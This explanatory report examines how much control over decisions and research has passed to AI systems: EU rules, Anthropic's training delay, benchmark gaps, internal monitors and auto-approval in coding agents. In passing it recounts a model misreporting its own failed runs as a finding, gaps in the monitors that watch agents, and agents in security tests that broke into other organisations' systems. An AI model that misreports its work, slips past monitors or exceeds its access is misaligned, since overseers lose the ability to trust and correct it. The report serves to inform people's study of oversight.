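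Liability makes more human reviews worth paying for, but organisations are liable for their staff's errors as well as their software's. A hospital that pays for every wrong diagnosis therefore has a reason to let the software decide once it is more accurate than the doctors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight more directly. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess loan applications. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires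 organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before either date. Even without the delay, Article 14 would not slow its arrival much, because AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses.

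### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

That leaves the closed research loop largely to the companies that could build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced what his company would do.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei explains, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident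 prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

The company also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects:

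| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | TED-AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic's staff keep testing new methods with existing models while the training run waits. The run that starts in January can therefore use better methods than one that started in November.

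The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new frontier model. Every model starts helping with research two weeks late, so its successor also arrives later, and the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The gain is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" in his September essay, and 126 days is about a third of one year.

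These estimates depend on how much each new model speeds up research. If AI speeds up research less than the AI Futures Project believes, a waiting period achieves less, but there is also more time without one. Lifland's figures for 60 to 90 days also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

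Both reactions can be right, because a company may lose much of its lead in six weeks and still do little to slow AI. The delay is evidence, though not conclusive, that managers at a leading company can hold back a major project under strong competition. Outsiders can't tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause.

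Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that one company's restraint can spread through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Staff across the industry seem less sure that this is enough. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development.

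Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland, who favours a pause, thinks making the risk very small will probably require an international agreement, because it will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China.

### Signing off without understanding

Even if all these brakes hold, people could still lose control if the person in charge has too little time or knowledge to judge what the AI proposes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people and AI, makes this objection. It describes AI systems as in effect decision-makers "even when humans formally retain final authority", because the systems determine which options people see.

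This can happen with quite simple software. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine treatments. If ProPublica's figures are right, the software effectively controlled the decisions even though the doctors had the authority to make them.

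The same thing could happen at the top of a company. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan appeared to accept that AI might make most of the decisions that Tim Cook then made as Apple's chief executive. The post acknowledges that it may have misunderstood him, but it raises a good question about the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. It is much less clear what they would move to if machines took over mental work as well.

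Rules that require human oversight can make the problem worse. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the checking those policies expect of them. A human signature can then make a bad system look safe and shift blame to the person who signed. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to understand the system, but it sets no minimum time for a decision or minimum share of errors they must catch.

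Courts don't have to accept a person's signature as proof that a person is in control. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to grant the loan.

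Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, want developers to build "white box agents", which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps in a form that people can follow and correct. In their example, if coding agents produced only machine code, engineers could run the programs but couldn't read or change them. Real coding agents write source code that engineers can inspect, partly because developers trained them on huge public collections of it. Lawyers and doctors have no comparable public record of how they reach their conclusions, so it would be harder to build white box agents for their work.

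Showing people an AI's reasoning may not be enough, since explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. People who check an AI's work also need time to read its explanations, and competition pushes firms to cut that time.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers have effective control. Airport security software sometimes inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A bank could do the same by adding 100 faulty recommendations to the 10,000 software recommendations that its loan officers see each month. If they approve 95 of the 100, their review provides little control. The bank could also switch the software off for a day to see whether its staff can still do the work.

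Such tests need cases with known answers, so they would work for loans and X-rays but not for deciding which company Apple should buy. Nobody knows the right answer to that question in advance, and the result may take ten years to appear. A chief executive who follows an AI's advice on such a question has to judge its reasons, and if he can't, he won't find that out from a test in time.

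## Whether benchmark trends describe real work

Benchmarks need tasks whose results someone can score, preferably with a program. That excludes deciding what Apple should buy and much ordinary office work. Forecasters who extend benchmark trends therefore assume that progress on tasks with checkable results carries over to the rest.

METR designed the time horizon partly because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). But the time horizon is still measured in hours of work on benchmark tasks.

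### What a benchmark leaves out

Suppose a company asks an engineer to speed up its payment page. She has to find out which customers complained, ask a colleague why the page loads some data twice, and remember that a similar change broke the tax calculation last year. She also has to decide when the page is fast enough. A benchmark version of the task supplies the code, sets a target load time of one second and includes a program to measure it. The programming may be just as hard, but whoever wrote the benchmark has already chosen the goal and gathered the information.

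Automatic scoring can also miss faults that a colleague would notice. In March 2026 METR reported that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench. Some changes broke unrelated code, ignored the project's conventions or didn't really fix the bug. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI because it had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would.

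Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, but those tasks may reveal little about how close either is to matching a competent employee. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives both as reasons why AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores.

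To measure part of the difference between benchmarks and real work, METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as mistakes that can't be undone and results that are hard to judge. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. This is some evidence that agents' performance on real work lags behind their benchmark performance by a constant amount, but it is limited because a program could score even the messy tasks.

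### How much a 50% success rate is worth

An agent that fails half the time can still save time if someone can check its results quickly. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and checking the agent's attempt takes one. If the person redoes the task whenever the agent fails, the average is one hour of checking plus four of work, or five hours. If checking takes five hours, the average rises to nine, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Delegation saves time only when checking takes less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time a person needs for the task.

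The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure. In work such as setting drug doses, one missed error can cost more than all the time saved, so a much higher success rate is necessary. Time horizons shrink quickly as the required rate rises, as METR's first published estimates for four models show:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
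| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 14 hours | about 1 hour | 14 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. METR's fitting method may exaggerate how much the ratio between the two horizons grew.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for most jobs. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to a 99% success rate gives a time horizon of about eight seconds, which is not believable. The curve predicts failure from task length alone, but models also make mistakes on short, easy tasks.

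Small slips add up when work has to be right every time. If a model gets each short task right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five in a row right 86% of the time and 50 in a row right only 22% of the time. Users could correct random errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't work if the model keeps making the same mistake.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

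A more direct way to find out whether AI helps with real work is to randomly choose which tasks people can use it for. METR did this in an early-2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it.

At the time, the best models had a 50% horizon of around an hour on METR's benchmark tasks. The trial's result is compatible with that figure, because the trial measured how much AI helped people who already knew the code, while the horizon compares AI working alone with people who are new to it. But the trial showed that models could do impressively well on a benchmark without helping some of the people best placed to use them.

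Those models are long out of date. In the follow-up that METR began in August 2025, returning developers needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models make developers materially faster, probably by more than the raw data suggest.

METR also now considers this kind of trial unreliable, because some developers refused to take part and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

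Developers also began running several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes without AI, and a developer runs three agents at once on separate tasks, each taking an hour. Each task now takes 20 minutes longer, but she completes three in an hour instead of one and a half. A study that times individual tasks would record a slowdown even though her output has doubled.

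### Real tasks at Epoch AI and in freelance work

Researchers can also give AI a real task and judge the result as they would judge an employee's. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI agents on his own recurring tasks. The agents failed all of them, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

By October, Epoch AI had expanded the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues scored each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

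Every result was either unusable or would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goals were clearer.

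A model that scores 65% could be much closer to success than it looks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 90% for each requirement, it meets all ten 35% of the time, and at 97% it meets them all 74% of the time. The share of attempts that meet every requirement can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. But success could also be much further away than it looks, because the unmet requirements are probably the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

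Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. This is sensible, but removing tasks that AI can do lowers the average score and hides some of the progress.

In November Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch AI's tasks. None met the standard for an employee, even though the first two lead the ECI.

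The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the result counts as a success only if a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared.

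By this measure, AI still fails at most real projects, but the odds of success have risen about sevenfold. Part of that gain came from giving the newer models better software for using tools. Clients can use such software too, so the gain is relevant to how fast firms could automate work.

### What OpenAI and Google report from internal use

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the benchmark trends by comparing them with the work AI agents do inside AI companies. Its estimates imply that OpenAI's agents can complete everyday research tasks about 12 minutes long with 80% success, and that the figure for Google's agents is about 9 minutes.

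| Projection for 80% success | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated from the ECI, for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

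The projected horizons in the table are estimates that Naam converted from ECI scores, because METR's tests become unreliable above 16 hours. A doubling time of 129 days means that horizons double 2.8 times a year. ECI has risen by 14 points a year, so each doubling corresponds to about five points, and a five-point error in the conversion would double or halve the gap. The choice of models has a larger effect, since using the best available models instead of matching ones makes the gap about four times as large.

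The internal data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, and cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share that agents completed without help between March and October rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

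Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough estimate of the internal horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% reliability is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and its slow growth fits his claim of a widening gap. But at 50% reliability the internal horizon doubled in five months, not much slower than METR's doubling time of 129 days. Whether the gap is widening therefore depends mostly on how reliable the agents have to be.

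The 80% estimates are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the estimated 80% horizon would rise to 28 minutes, even though the agents had done worse.

### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

OpenAI's researchers set their own tasks and can change which ones they delegate to agents. Success rates will understate the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder work, and overstate it if they learn to delegate only tasks that suit an agent. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks did change, so the figures reflect both better agents and changes in the tasks they were given.

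Agents' success depends as much on the type of work as on its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. On the October curve, success falls from 79% to 25% when tasks become almost 40 times as long. So a different mix of work could produce a gap as large as Naam's 33, even with the same agents.

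Another difference is that METR's agents work alone, while OpenAI's researchers can step in to help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes an AI "research intern" that does well-defined tasks while people set the priorities. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, agents and people together succeeded on more than 70%. The Rundown AI adds that the earlier report's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which METR does not have to do because it scores tasks automatically.

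Some research tasks are also impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was only a statistical accident, or to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If its horizons on the possible tasks are two hours at 50% success and 24 minutes at 80%, its 80% horizon on all tasks is five minutes. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, neither an agent nor a human researcher can have an 80% horizon.

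Naam treats impossible tasks as one of three main objections to his comparison. The others are that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert from and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less detail about its agents' success.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of it with people still involved. The model scored 166 on the ECI in October, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Different definitions of acceleration and Anthropic's stronger internal models may explain some of this contrast. Still, a company's ECI score does not show how much AI speeds up its research.

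These differences weaken Naam's exact ratios more than his general point. Agents that seem able to work for hours on a benchmark still fail at many shorter tasks that researchers actually give them, and people who know the work have to catch those failures.

### A fixed lag or a widening gap

If real work lags behind benchmarks by a fixed factor, forecasters can correct for it by moving their dates later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at 129 days per doubling. A factor of 41 adds about a month, and a factor of 133 makes the delay about two and a half years. These are large corrections to a forecast for 2027, but they don't change the shape of the trend.

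A widening gap is a more serious problem, because the benchmark's doubling time would not apply to real work. The table starts from Naam's 12 minutes at 80% success in October 2026 and shows when agents would reach longer tasks if progress continued at each of three constant rates.

| Doubling time for real work | Eight-hour day | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 days (fixed lag) | autumn 2028 | spring 2030 | mid-2031 |
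| 258 days (half as fast) | mid-2030 | autumn 2033 | early 2036 |
| 19 months (OpenAI's rough trend at 80%) | early 2035 | early 2042 | 2047 |

The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. Starting at 24 minutes instead of 12 makes every date earlier by one doubling, while lengthening the doubling time from 129 days to 19 months delays the date for tasks that take a working month by about 12 years. The last row also depends on the fragile estimate from OpenAI's data, and agents may not keep improving at that rate.

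METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks and OpenAI's internal trend at 50% success both support a fixed lag, while Naam's comparison at 80% supports a widening gap. Both patterns could continue together for a while. Agents would then complete ever longer projects about half the time but keep making frequent mistakes on short ones. They would be very useful for work that people can easily check, but much less so where an unnoticed mistake has serious consequences.

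New data could distinguish between the two readings fairly soon. If the lag is fixed, OpenAI's 80% horizon should rise from 12 minutes to about 32 minutes by April 2027. At the 19-month rate, it would reach only 15 minutes. The comparison would have to use the same kinds of task at both dates, because a change in what researchers delegate could easily hide a difference of that size.

An even better test would run every new model on a fixed set of real tasks. Human experts who know the project should also try a sample of the tasks, to show how long they take and how many are impossible. METR could then test the same models, with the same tools, on its benchmark. If the time horizons on the real tasks and on the benchmark grew at the same rate, at both 50% and 80% success, forecasters could keep using METR's trend and subtract a fixed lag.

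Naam calls on Anthropic to publish success rates as detailed as OpenAI's. This data would be especially valuable because the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic.

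## How much control has been handed over so far

How far a handover has gone depends on who sets the agent's goal, who approves the result, who can reverse it, and whether the people checking the work would notice a mistake. An agent's success rate doesn't show how much authority it has.

AI companies are the natural place to look first, because their staff get new models before anyone else.

### Anthropic's automation index

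In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The scale for the research figures comes from Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) split the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each one:

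| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups or polishing | Work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3 (collaborates) | Large parts, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
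| 5 (autonomous) | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied this scale to its own list of tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. For each of the 378 most detailed categories, Claude investigated how staff do the work, and a separate Claude grader assigned the rating.

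In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The work it led was rated 4, and more than 90% of all the work was rated at least 3, so about two-thirds was rated exactly 3. None was rated 5.

At level 4 a person still makes the request and approves the output, so people keep formal authority over all of this work, and the 26% is not the share of decisions that Anthropic has given away. The steep rise could also come from many tasks reaching level 4 at about the same time. If half the tasks were just below level 4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the model would be enough to raise them to it. Narayanan warns against reading the chart as the automation of research itself, which is consistent with these definitions.

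Claude also graded its own contribution. According to a Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), outsiders would need a method that all companies share and a check of the grader by a third party or another company's model to confirm the index. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

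### Who chooses the research

The percentage of tasks automated is a poor measure of control, because a few tasks determine the direction of all the others. Epoch AI's map has six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The "decide" category covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. If five of 60 tasks were in this category, a company could automate the other 55, or 92% of the total, while people still chose every project. Automating only those five would put the figure at 8%, yet the company could lose control of its research.

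OpenAI used the same map to sort what its agents wrote between January and August 2026. The agents did more in every category, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. OpenAI says people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

The statement is better evidence than OpenAI's measurement, which counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a tiny share of the tokens even if agents made half the plans.

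AI is getting better at some of these choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing which project gets the computing power. But if researchers usually accept Claude's suggestions, Claude can end up setting the direction of the research through many small decisions.

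*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes this as the risk in moving from AI that collaborates to AI that leads.

Computing power is easier to track than research judgement. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research used 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, and 12% of the computing power spent on the part of that work that AI led. IT之家 notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so these shares understate the effort that goes into it. Anthropic publishes these figures partly because outsiders can verify computing power better than most other inputs, so limiting it would be practical if companies agreed to slow down.

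### What people see of the agents' work

About 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform in August, and agents across the company made more than a billion decisions that month. Staff could not approve each decision individually, so software does most of the checking.

One automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or more than 20,000 in the month. Another monitor checks transcripts of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and around 50 of the most serious go to a person.

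A person therefore sees one flagged transcript in 2,000. If reading one took ten minutes, reading all of them would take more than 400 full-time staff.

Whether this amounts to control depends on what the monitors miss. Anthropic reports that they cover 100% of agents' actions, but a monitor can examine an action without recognising that it is harmful. Park points out that outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour, and that independent testers should try to get past them. People decide what the monitors should look for but see only the actions that the monitors flag, so they would not see a harmful action that the monitors missed.

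The agents' share of the work is growing quickly elsewhere too. Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By the middle of August, they ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. An agent may also pass parts of its task to dozens of others, so the person who started it sees only the first agent in the chain.

### How users stopped approving each step

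Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a more widely visible example of a handover. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and until August 2026 it normally asked for permission before each action.

Many users turned off approval requests as they gained experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that newer users let Claude run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. They had replaced advance approval with supervision, which can work well if the user is watching and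 the action can be undone.

The longest one in a thousand turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The long turns grew without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust explains the change better than new abilities do. The study concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

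In coding sessions with Claude, users kept much more control over what to build than over how to build it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

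Users who delegated execution usually understood the subject they were working on. People who knew their subject well set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. For example, an accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must follow can give them to Claude, let Claude write the code, and still notice when the totals are wrong.

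The figures probably overstate human control of coding agents in general. They cover only sessions in which a person and Claude take turns, and leave out the large amount of work agents do without a person in the conversation. Claude's 30% share of planning is also not small.

### Testing whether approval works

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code stopped asking most individual and small-team users for permission at each step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, now reviews each action instead. The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

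Anthropic's main reason was that the human check had become a habit. Users approved 97% of the requests. Most requests are harmless, so this number alone proves little, but the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and in each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers and the classifier judged the same commands:

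| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so adding a human check to the automatic one would have added almost nothing. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

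These testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a deleted file did them no harm, and people may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that don't stop to ask can work longer. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

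Users review plans much more seriously than requests to run commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is short, arrives once, and concerns something the user cares about, while requests to run commands can arrive many times in an afternoon.

The change increased oversight for some users, because a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in a mode that skips permission requests. At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, so the new default removed a check that many people had already given up. Users can still switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

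### Agents that send email and buy things

Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but there is no equivalent way to undo a message an agent sends to a user's landlord or a flight it books.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them on 2 December to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

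Dots can also act without waiting for an instruction. For example, if a user has set only a general aim, such as saving money, the agent might cancel a subscription that is about to renew. The agent then does part of the goal-setting that the user would have done by asking for the cancellation, even when each decision is trivial.

The number of accounts shows how many people have tried such an agent but not what they let it do, since someone may connect a calendar but no bank card. People still use AI fairly cautiously at work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people. But Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that people who use AI for work mostly use it for only part of a task.

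### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers have carefully measured the results of a partial handover in medicine. In the standard Swedish programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

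Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. With AI support, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and false alarms were no more common. Women in the AI group were also 12% less likely to have a cancer diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance.

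In interim results, the number of readings fell by 44%. If 100 women previously needed 200 readings, they now need about 112, so at most about 12 women still get a second reader.

The health service chose the goal, and a radiologist still decides whether to call a woman back, but AI now decides how much human attention each woman gets. This is a real transfer of control, because a person now has one chance instead of two to notice a cancer in a low-scoring image. But the people who made the transfer compared the new system's results with the old one's before adopting it widely, which few companies do when they remove a review step.

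The trial doesn't show that the remaining radiologist is necessary. Both groups had human readers, so it didn't test AI alone. It also doesn't show how long hospitals would still be able to return to double reading, which depends on how many radiologists they keep training.

### Trading programs and the flash crash

Stock markets handed trade execution over to computers long before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. The two US market regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

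An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked an index of large American companies. A person chose a program to sell them and set its rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

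The futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and began to rise. The prices of many individual shares kept swinging wildly for several more minutes, and some shares sold for a cent. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those before the crash.

People had kept the power to halt the market, but an exchange rule triggered the five-second pause automatically. People were too slow to do much during the crash itself. They used their judgement beforehand, when they wrote the rule, and afterwards, when they cancelled trades.

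Regulators responded within weeks by adding automatic pauses for individual shares, and they later reduced the size of the market fall that stops all share trading. The market-wide limits stopped trading four times in March 2020. Nobody went back to approving trades by hand, and programs still do most of the trading.

### What companies did after agents broke out of tests

A company that finds its AI agents doing harm could delegate less to them. Several developers had reason to do so in 2026, when agents in security tests broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

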